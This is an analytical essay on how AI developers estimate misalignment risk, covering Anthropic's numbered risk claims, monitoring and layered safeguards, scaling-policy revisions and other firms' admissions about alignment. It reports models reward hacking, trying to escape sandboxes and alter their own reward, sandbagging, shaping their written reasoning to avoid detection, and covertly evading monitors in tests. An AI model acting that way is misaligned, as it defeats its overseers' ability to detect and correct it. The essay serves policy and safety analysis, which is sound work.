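Anthropic considers some of these lines of evidence stronger than others. It rates the fault "unlikely" based on earlier models and the alignment assessment, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on the deliberate experiments and the training process. It became less sure of the second line of evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

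One of Anthropic's own experiments further weakens that second line. Reward hacking is when a model finds a loophole that earns a reward without properly doing the task. The Japanese trade press article *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* describes how Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its isolated environment, attack internal systems and change its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's published models behaved as dangerously. The experiment was artificial because Anthropic had concentrated the flawed tasks, but the tasks came from its real training process, and an earlier review had found problems of some kind in more than 10% of the training environments in use. The difference between a deliberately misaligned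 model and an ordinary one may therefore depend partly on how many flawed tasks slip through.

Claim 4 concerns faults that appear only in particular situations. The evidence is the same kind as for Claim 3 but weaker, because testers have fewer chances to see a rare fault. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to turn such a fault into a catastrophe, and that its current models are not capable enough to do so. This argument is plausible for today's models but will weaken as models become more capable.

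Claim 5 is that the safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm inside Anthropic, the argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts. Some of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitors would probably notice at least one, and Anthropic would then respond in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitors catch each attempt 30% of the time. The chance that they miss all of ten independent attempts is 0.7^10, or about 3%. But they would miss a single attempt 70% of the time, and ten attempts that exploit the same gap in the monitoring might be no easier to catch than one.

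This chain is much less useful for irreversible harm, since one success is enough. Anthropic treats that case separately and expects to notice an escaping model before it does serious damage. Anthropic (2025) had drawn a similar distinction in its report on Claude Opus 4, finding strong reassurance against routes to harm that needed long, reliable and undetected work, but less against one-off actions. In August, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm was less likely from use outside the company than from use inside it, but it was only "somewhat" confident that it could prevent such harm from outside use.

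Claim 6 is that safeguards are somewhat likely to stop catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment is the worst case, and Anthropic relies mainly on it being unlikely.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, suggests that the low rating may not depend much on alignment assessments. The post examined Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company argued that it would probably have detected coherent misalignment. According to the post, such assessments are not yet critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even without considering the results. If so, risk claims will have to rely much more on these assessments when models become more capable.

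The remaining two claims cover the rest of the total. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight routes include those that matter. The support is essentially that Anthropic thought hard about what could go wrong and could not come up with more. This makes it less likely that an obvious route is missing, but it gives little idea of how much risk might come from routes nobody has thought of. Claim 8 is that misalignment that someone engineers on purpose adds little risk. Anthropic argues that such a person would have to plant a capable and well-hidden fault without setting off its monitoring, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way.

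### The claim about covert abilities

Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine the methods that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. The claim is a reason to trust the evidence behind the factors. It does not appear in the table because it does not estimate any of them.

Nearly all of that evidence consists of things that Anthropic looked for and did not find. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, reported that monitors of internal use had found no sandbagging and no long-term deception. They had found the model working around safety measures, apparently to complete a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they checked. These results are good evidence of good behaviour if the monitors would have caught a deceptive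 model, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

The size of the difference can be calculated. Suppose that a developer initially gives a severe hidden fault a 10% chance of existing, and that its tests would expose such a fault nine times in ten. A sound model always passes. (These numbers are invented too.) By Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance that a model which passes has the fault is

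(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%

If the model can hide well enough that the tests would expose it only two times in ten, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8.2%

The test results are the same in both cases. What differs is the developer's belief about the model's ability to hide.

Claims 2 to 6 all depend on that belief to some degree. Claim 2 assumes that the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen isn't the visible part of something worse. The argument for Claim 3 from earlier models works only if Anthropic would have noticed a severe fault in those models, and the argument from the alignment assessment needs the same assumption about the current models. Claim 4 relies on both arguments. Claims 5 and 6 require monitors that can catch a model trying to avoid them. Claim 7 is largely separate, since a list of routes can be complete or incomplete regardless of what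 the models can hide. Claim 8 depends partly on the belief, because a planted fault would do more damage in a model that could conceal it.

If Claim 1 is wrong, several factors in the estimate rise together. This also affects how strongly the four lines of evidence together support Claim 3. Several moderately strong arguments can jointly make a fault very unlikely if each would fail for a different reason, but they provide much less support if one deceptive model could defeat most of them.

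Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. The list also includes the possibility that such abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, either to improve their chances of release or because they are reluctant to behave dishonestly. A test of covert abilities asks a model to deceive a monitor, so a model that is reluctant to deceive might score badly, and a developer might wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill.

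### Safeguards that fail together

Independence matters just as much for the layers of safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that three safeguards each miss 10% of a model's harmful actions. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a common cause defeats all three safeguards 5% of the time. Perhaps in those cases the model has worked out how the whole monitoring system operates. Each safeguard still misses 10% of actions overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of them when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three miss the same action is then

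0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

The combined failure rate is fifty times higher than before, but a developer that measured the safeguards one at a time would get 10% for each in both cases and could not tell a combined rate of 0.1% from one of 5%. A fourth safeguard that also misses 10% would reduce the combined rate to 0.01% if all four failed independently. If it shared the common weakness, the rate would stay at about 5%.

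Some of Anthropic's layers are automated monitors that read records of the models' work afterwards. Others block an action before it can do damage. These include sandboxes (isolated computing environments), classifiers, reviews of proposed code changes, and protection against theft of the models. Code review and theft protection are unlikely to fail for the same reason, while monitors that read what a model writes are more likely to share a weakness.

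The model's written reasoning is one possible source of such a weakness, because testers and monitors both learn a great deal from reading it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists episodes covered by the August report, including one in which Anthropic's training exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". If a model earns a better grade when its reasoning looks good, it may learn to write reasoning that looks good whatever it is about to do. That would weaken both the alignment assessment and the monitoring. The list also includes an instance in which agents had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring, so the quality of the monitors would have made no difference.

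Anthropic also uses its own models as monitors, and a monitor may share blind spots with the model it monitors because their training was similar. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, its main offline monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

A claim about layered safeguards can be accurate for one use of a model and false for another, as the summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests show. Anthropic had relied mainly on a sandbox's configuration to keep its models off the internet during these tests, and ITmedia reports that the company admitted it should not have depended on a single layer. It has since added classifiers that stop a test and alert a person if a model tries to break out, moved its riskiest tests into stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to monitor network traffic in real time.

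### How Anthropic revises the argument

Breaking the estimate into numbered claims lets Anthropic change one part without rewriting the rest. In February, its four main claims about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned what Anthropic expected based on earlier models and training, the results of the alignment assessment, the model's inability to undermine that assessment, and its limited ability to reason without leaving a written trace or to carry out long tasks. The August list has no separate claim that the models are bad at long tasks, and its claim about abilities covers only what a model can do covertly. This change is sensible because an argument from general weakness gets less convincing as models improve.

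The September system card for Mythos 5.1 revisited the August claims. Anthropic left Claims 5 to 8 unchanged and reported new evidence on Claim 1. On LinuxArena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. It was also slightly better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. It did no better on SHADE-Arena, another test of hidden tasks.

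Anthropic argued that this did not significantly weaken Claim 1, because its monitor had improved as well. Mythos Preview succeeded covertly in 15% of attempts against the older monitor in use when it was assessed. Against the newer monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without reasoning first and 13.9% when it reasoned first. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not much better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at undermining the oversight in place when the company deployed it.

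The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the balance between model and monitor has stayed roughly the same, not that the starting point was good enough. In the test, between one in seven and one in five of the new model's attempts succeeded unnoticed. Whether that counts as lacking "strong" covert abilities depends on what a model could achieve with a few successes, which the rate doesn't measure.

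Anthropic also said that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker evidence than its assessment of Mythos 5, because its staff had used the new model less. It did not think this changed its overall confidence in Claims 3 and 4, since several lines of evidence support each claim. Anthropic deserves credit for naming the weakness, but those lines of evidence are less independent than its reasoning suggests.

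Anthropic did not derive the overall rating mechanically from the eight claims. When it raised the rating to "low" after the summer's incidents, it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one. An honest developer may well allow for a possible mistake in its argument as a whole. But if the rating includes an allowance that the breakdown omits, outsiders cannot work out how large it is or check whether the next report treats it consistently.

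Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outsiders a formal role in this process. Its section on external review covers the choice of reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of their reviews. METR's review of the August misalignment argument was more limited than later ones should be. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to it before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. They made minor changes to the review after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions.

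### Risk reports and safety cases

The August argument looks much like a safety case, with a top-level conclusion, numbered claims beneath it and evidence under each claim. Even people close to the practice use the terms "safety case" and "risk report" loosely. The 2025 pilot on Claude Opus 4 was deliberately called a "risk report", but its first-listed author later gave a talk about the same work titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

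The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman explained that the usual safety argument, which relies on one of three claims, had proved inadequate for current models. The claims are that the model lacks the ability to do harm, that it is aligned, or that people can control it even if it isn't. Models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so a safety argument could no longer rely on inability alone. The pilot therefore stated, for each route to harm, how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, its goals, Anthropic's capacity to detect and respond, and features of the route itself. The August formula combines similar factors more explicitly by multiplying the probability of misalignment, the harm it could do and the share that safeguards would miss.

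The August report lacks an acceptance criterion. To turn it into a safety case, Anthropic would have had to set a limit on the expected harm from one particular use, such as employees' work with Mythos 5 inside the company, and argue that the harm was below it. When the summer's incidents raised doubts about the models, Anthropic would then have had to show that the risk was still below the limit, or stop that use until it could. Instead, it raised the risk rating in the report and left how to respond to a separate decision.

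A safety case also has a narrower scope. Anthropic said its February report assessed all of the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use. A safety case for one product could be sound while another model, used internally with fewer controls, created most of the danger. The broader document is more useful to an outsider who wants to know how dangerous a developer's work is.

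A developer writing a safety case knows from the start which conclusion the case must reach, and may be tempted to interpret uncertain evidence as supporting it. A developer writing a risk report is free to report a higher risk than before, as Anthropic did in August. But if no result would count as failure, readers can't tell how bad the findings would have to be before the developer changed course. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing its risk limit before its estimate, and by letting someone else judge whether the estimate is below the limit.

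## The argument that demanding a solution makes companies overclaim

A developer that publishes a risk limit in advance lets outsiders see when it should change course. The argument's third premise is that such a limit can also affect the risk estimate. If a company must stop whenever it cannot show that a model is safe, the people assessing the model have a strong reason to conclude that it is safe.

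### How a costly stop can bend an assessment

Suppose a company has promised to pause if its model crosses some capability threshold, and the tests leave the question open. The assessors put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at p. A pause would cost the company C. Carrying on with a model that had in fact crossed would cost it L, in damage and lost reputation. A company that only wants to keep its expected costs down will announce a crossing when

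p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

In an invented example, L is 100 and p is 30%. If the promise only calls for safeguards the company can afford, so that C is 5, the company will announce a crossing at any p above 5%, including the 30% here. If the promise calls for a long pause and C is 60, the company will use the same evidence to announce that the model is below the threshold, and only a p above 60% would change that.

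The company could honestly say that the chance is 30% and that a pause is not worth the cost. If it says instead that the model is below the threshold, it presents a decision about costs as a finding about the model. This can happen without anyone lying, because an assessor may look harder for flaws in an alarming result than in a reassuring one. L, the loss the company counts from a catastrophe, also leaves out most of the harm to other people, so the company's cut-off is higher than the one the public would choose.

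The penalty matters much less when the evidence is clear. At a p of 2% or 98%, the company in the example makes the same announcement whichever penalty it faces. The penalty causes trouble when the evidence stays unclear for a long time.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy is the main evidence that a real company has been in this position. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that from October 2024 the company had to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from each threshold, so doubt counted against the model. People generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves at the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky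 saw no plausible way to have that level of security by then except to pause, potentially for years, or to put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

In the terms of the example, C was enormous. In this setting, he describes pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track.

The evidence was also unclear. Anthropic turned on its stricter protections in May 2025, and more than nine months later it could neither make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low nor find compelling evidence that it was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a company can no longer win the argument that risk is low but can't yet persuade others that it is high, and he expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time.

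These policies were originally based on the assumption that the gap was narrow. The plan was for a company that reached a dangerous level of ability to say so, stop, and use the moment to press governments for rules that bound everyone. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine one line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the alarm to convince anybody. He fears that a company that stopped in the grey zone would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

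### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason for rewriting the policy. If it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI compared the two versions in detail, and the main differences are these:

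| Subject | Until February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for the next level are not ready | Pause, with an exception if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much stronger models | Anthropic's own commitments | Mostly recommendations to the industry |
| Public assessment | Argue that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards meet the standard | State the level of risk, and why the benefits justify it |
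| Plans for better safety | Standards for later levels, never clearly defined | A public roadmap of goals that do not bind the company |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of progress |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until it matches them. The first delay also ends once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant, so the pressure that Karnofsky describes could now affect how close it judges its rivals to be.

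For everything else, the roadmap is supposed to push the company to improve, as the threat of a pause did before. Karnofsky compares it to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for breaking through its own classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to break them. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October. A company can evidently meet a demanding target without threatening to stop work, though Anthropic chose this target partly because it looked achievable and then judged the result itself.

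Karnofsky hopes Risk Reports will be more honest because Anthropic's public assessments no longer have to reach a particular conclusion to avoid a pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models.

### How much the testimony shows

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He is well placed to describe the pressure and had every reason to find it intolerable, but he still thinks Anthropic's calls were reasonable. By his account, then, the assessors were under pressure and withstood it, though he was under pressure too and might not have noticed if they hadn't. Either way, this is not an example of a company that overclaimed because a policy would have punished it for candour.

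A second insider, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas, supports him on the incentives. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Thomas at length, including his statement that the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". Thomas is more convincing than an advocate would be because he regretted the end of that approach and criticised how he and his colleagues had talked about it. However, he works for the same company and thinks the new policy is better.

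Two events from May 2025 are more informative because they show what Anthropic did under the old policy. It admitted that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although the admission obliged it to build and run expensive safeguards. This counts against the idea that a penalty always stops companies from disclosing bad news. It also fits the formula, since the safeguards were achievable and C was comparatively small. Karnofsky similarly concludes that a self-imposed requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with such weapons.

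The security half of the same decision is less flattering to Anthropic. On 14 May 2025 the company amended its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed that the company was aiming to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question did not depend on it. The reason was defensible and the company published the change, but it made the change in the same month that it declared the protections active. A company under pressure may not need to exaggerate its safeguards if it can loosen the standard they have to meet.

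### What the promise to stop was worth

Critics of the rewrite say that the penalty was what gave Anthropic's statements their value. People will believe a company that calls its model dangerous and stops selling it, because nobody gives up that much money for show. If the company keeps selling the model, people can reply that it cannot be very worried. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that might have moved governments to act, and that a report that finds unacceptable risk but still justifies release will not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR, whom thezvi also quotes, worries about "frog-boiling", in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

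Thezvi adds that promises of this kind are enforced only by people getting angry when a company breaks them. Karnofsky complains that outsiders came to treat the old policy as hard commitments that Anthropic could hardly revise. Thezvi replies that this reaction was what made the commitments worth anything. Many people had relied on them. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone objected that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were very clear and that the objector plainly had not read the policy. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the conditions were and did not mean that they would never change.

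The critics are right that a heavy penalty for calling a model dangerous makes the admission more convincing. But the penalty also makes the admission much rarer, since a company will make it only when nearly certain. A claim that a model is below the threshold then becomes less informative, because a company would make that claim in almost any case of doubt. Removing the penalty should produce more frequent but less convincing warnings. Which is better depends on whether the audience needs regular, candid estimates or one unmistakable alarm.

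Another reply is that the old promise was never as demanding as it looked. It had always contained an exception for rivals, and GovAI already thought an actual pause unlikely. In GovAI's view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would also have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that the extra risk it created was small even when it wasn't. GovAI, thezvi and Habryka agree that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one that nobody intends to honour, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. Their remaining criticism is mostly that Anthropic let people believe for years that it intended to honour the promise.

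A company can also take costly action without promising it beforehand. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying a model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial. The following month Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. Thezvi had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Six weeks is a significant delay in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, only a few months often separate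 the leading American companies, but it is much shorter than the pause of years that the old policy seemed to threaten.

### Reworded thresholds and softer labels

Even without an automatic stop, companies have reasons to want good news. Customers, investors and governments react to what a company reports, and a company can ease that pressure through its wording, including its choice of risk label. Anthropic graded its August claims with terms such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and an outsider would find it hard to show that an assessor should have picked the next higher label. The only change so far, however, was an increase, when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the summer's incidents.

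Thresholds are the other place, and here there is a record to examine. The chart of changes to the automated research threshold in 2026 is short:

- In February Anthropic replaced its two thresholds with one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.
- In April it revised how it would judge this, calling the revisions mostly clarifications but acknowledging some changes of substance.
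- In July it revised the test again.

Under the July wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline pace and automated research is the probable cause. The baseline includes the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to the work.

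Under the July change, AI tools could account for half of all progress without the threshold being met. Anthropic illustrates the normal pace as a ninefold yearly increase in effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Suppose chips become scarce, so that the yearly increase would be only threefold without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the tools have doubled the pace there would have been without them, and half of all progress comes from them. But the overall pace is still the normal one, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. That makes sense for that danger, but someone who wanted to know how much AI research AI was doing would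 be falsely reassured.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February version applied to models that could significantly help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Under the May version, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is a harder test than giving significant help. But the new version covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, which is an easier test. Anthropic says it wanted to track the threat more closely, and the change does not clearly favour the company.

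The disappearance of the entry-level researcher threshold does support this argument. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old promise to develop an affirmative case was tied to that threshold, and that the company no longer makes the promise. The remaining threshold is much higher, and there Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument.

None of this shows that the old penalty was harmless. Anthropic has changed its thresholds under both systems. In October 2024, while the penalty was in force, it downgraded a threshold on models' ability to copy themselves and survive independently to a checkpoint. Since Anthropic dates and explains each change, outsiders can at least compare the texts, which they cannot do when an assessor privately decides against a label.

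In November 2026 the new system faced something like a test. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and on 2 November it told investors in a filing that it might soon meet the automated research threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice significant acceleration and might miss it again. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the decision rested on what Anthropic expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading.

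Karnofsky's theory would predict this. With the pause gone, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had crossed a threshold descended from one he thought it would have been ruinous to cross. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), the announcement calls for wider monitoring of what the models do, stronger security and more intensive testing, all of which a company can do while it keeps working. But American securities law could also explain the announcement, because it punishes misleading statements to investors and so gave Anthropic a strong legal reason not to understate the matter. On that account, the penalty for overclaiming produced the candour, and removing the penalty for bad news mattered less. The admission about past acceleration also makes it harder to rely on Karnofsky's view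 that earlier calls were reasonable, though it does not show that any particular call was wrong.

### Judges who do not pay for the answer

In the formula, C distorts the announcement because the company making it also bears the cost. If someone else decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, the company can still face a pause, but the judge gains nothing by avoiding one. Premise 3 therefore counts against companies judging their own models at least as much as it counts against strict requirements. GovAI complained that under version 3.0 Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", and Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

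Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. Karnofsky's reasons are that reviewers would have great public credibility, that Anthropic could not easily answer them without revealing secrets, and that truly independent candidates are scarce because so many of its staff have friends in AI safety organisations or might donate to them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether to go ahead, so an outside reviewer can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it.

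In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. As Mathur describes them, his proposals rely mainly on requiring it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. A model could still be held back, but the company would no longer decide whether it was safe enough. Much would depend on the details, such as the threshold for blocking. Calvin had criticised an earlier draft bill from Anthropic for setting that threshold enormously high.

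The problem would remain with an outside judge, because the company would still hold most of the evidence and have a reason to present it favorably, so the evaluators' access matters. In the grey zone, a regulator would also know no more than anyone else and would need a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. Giving it to the company could release harmful models, and giving it to the public could block harmless ones. The advantage is that the regulator could say openly that the evidence was unclear and that it had decided anyway.

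### Three different demands

Press coverage of Anthropic's old policy shows how easily people confuse what a company promised with what they would like it to promise. TIME, in a passage that thezvi quotes, described the policy as a pledge never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic had promised measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels, which is much weaker than a guarantee. Someone who asks for solved alignment might want a company to claim a solution, to have one before releasing a model, or to have one before building far stronger systems. Premise 3 affects these demands very differently.

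Demanding that companies claim to have solved alignment does invite overclaiming, because if nobody can prove a model aligned, any company that meets the demand is asserting more than it knows, whatever pressure or penalties it faces. But it is hard to find a serious critic who makes this demand. Even in its most ambitious advice to the industry, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals from training "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". A model with serious faults could meet the second condition if its safeguards were good enough.

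Companies can honestly answer a demand for a solution before release by saying that they have none. But they then cannot release the product, so the pressure to overclaim is strongest here, and a company that judges itself is most likely to persuade itself that what it has is good enough. Karnofsky's experience is relevant, though the old policy asked only for adequate safeguards. It is a reason to have someone other than the company make the judgement, but it does not show that releasing a model without a solution is wise. The demand also misses much of the danger because it applies only to release, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than outside it.

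Demanding that companies have a solution before they build far stronger systems puts much less pressure on what they report about current ones. A developer can consistently say that today's model poses little risk and that it does not know how to align a much more capable successor. Anthropic has come close to saying both. According to UA.News, it told investors, while trying to sell them shares, that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build later generations safely without meaningful human oversight. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and would not want Anthropic to stop because of it, but he still thinks the company should stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause.

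The main reply to him is that rivals would carry on, but that concerns marginal risk, not honesty. Premise 3 matters again only when somebody has to decide which future system counts as far stronger. If the developer decides, it will have the same reasons as before to draw the line beyond its next model.

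## What companies have said about lacking reliable alignment methods

Companies have mostly said in published statements that they have not solved alignment, despite any pressure to claim otherwise. Since 2023, several of the largest developers have written that they lack a reliable way to align very capable models. Some of these admissions are remarks about the whole field that did not require the company to give anything up, while others came with a decision to stop a training run or cancel a product.

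### General statements about the field

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It described three possible situations and did not claim to know which was real. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, alignment is achievable but takes a major scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and the most useful thing safety researchers can do is collect the evidence and warn everyone else.

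In July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team for what it called superalignment and wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. Its main method relied on people judging a model's answers, and people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

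Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to train an aligned model, and they also monitor it and restrict its access to limit harm if the training fails. Planning for that failure is a partial admission that the training may not be reliable, though a careful engineer would do so even with a method that usually worked.

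In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI also warned against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will keep producing aligned models without special effort. It said that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are useful for future systems "but not definitive". This counts against Anthropic's argument from the good record of its earlier models, though Anthropic has other evidence.

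By November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), was that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Altman added that monitorability (how reliably people can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour) and alignment would limit progress in the near term. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, about OpenAI's 2025 statement, had made the related argument that even if researchers solved alignment in every useful sense, competition would push companies to hand AI systems more and more authority.

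If Altman and Brockman are right, a model could be dangerous even if the claim that its alignment is solved is true. A developer who had proved a model aligned would still need to estimate its risk. This is a reason to prefer risk claims even for someone who rejects the argument's first premise and thinks proof is possible.

In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit for releasing a model: it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK. A developer that accepts a lying rate just under 50% is plainly not claiming that its model is aligned, though readers have to infer this from the number. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for models that act against their developers' intentions, so it contained neither an admission about alignment nor a claim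 to have solved it.

### Statements about a named model

Outsiders can test an admission about a specific model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, on 3 September 2026. Along with some bad news about Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

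Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit alignment that did not depend on the chain of thought, but noted that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

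Half as many flags does not mean half as much misbehaviour if the monitors now catch a smaller share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves 10 times in 1,000 tasks and the monitors catch 80% of these, which gives 8 flags. Astra gets 4 flags in the same number of tasks. If the monitors still catch 80%, Astra misbehaved 5 times. If they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 10 times, as often as Sol. A drop from 80% to 40% is unlikely, since OpenAI's monitoring also examines what a model does with its tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

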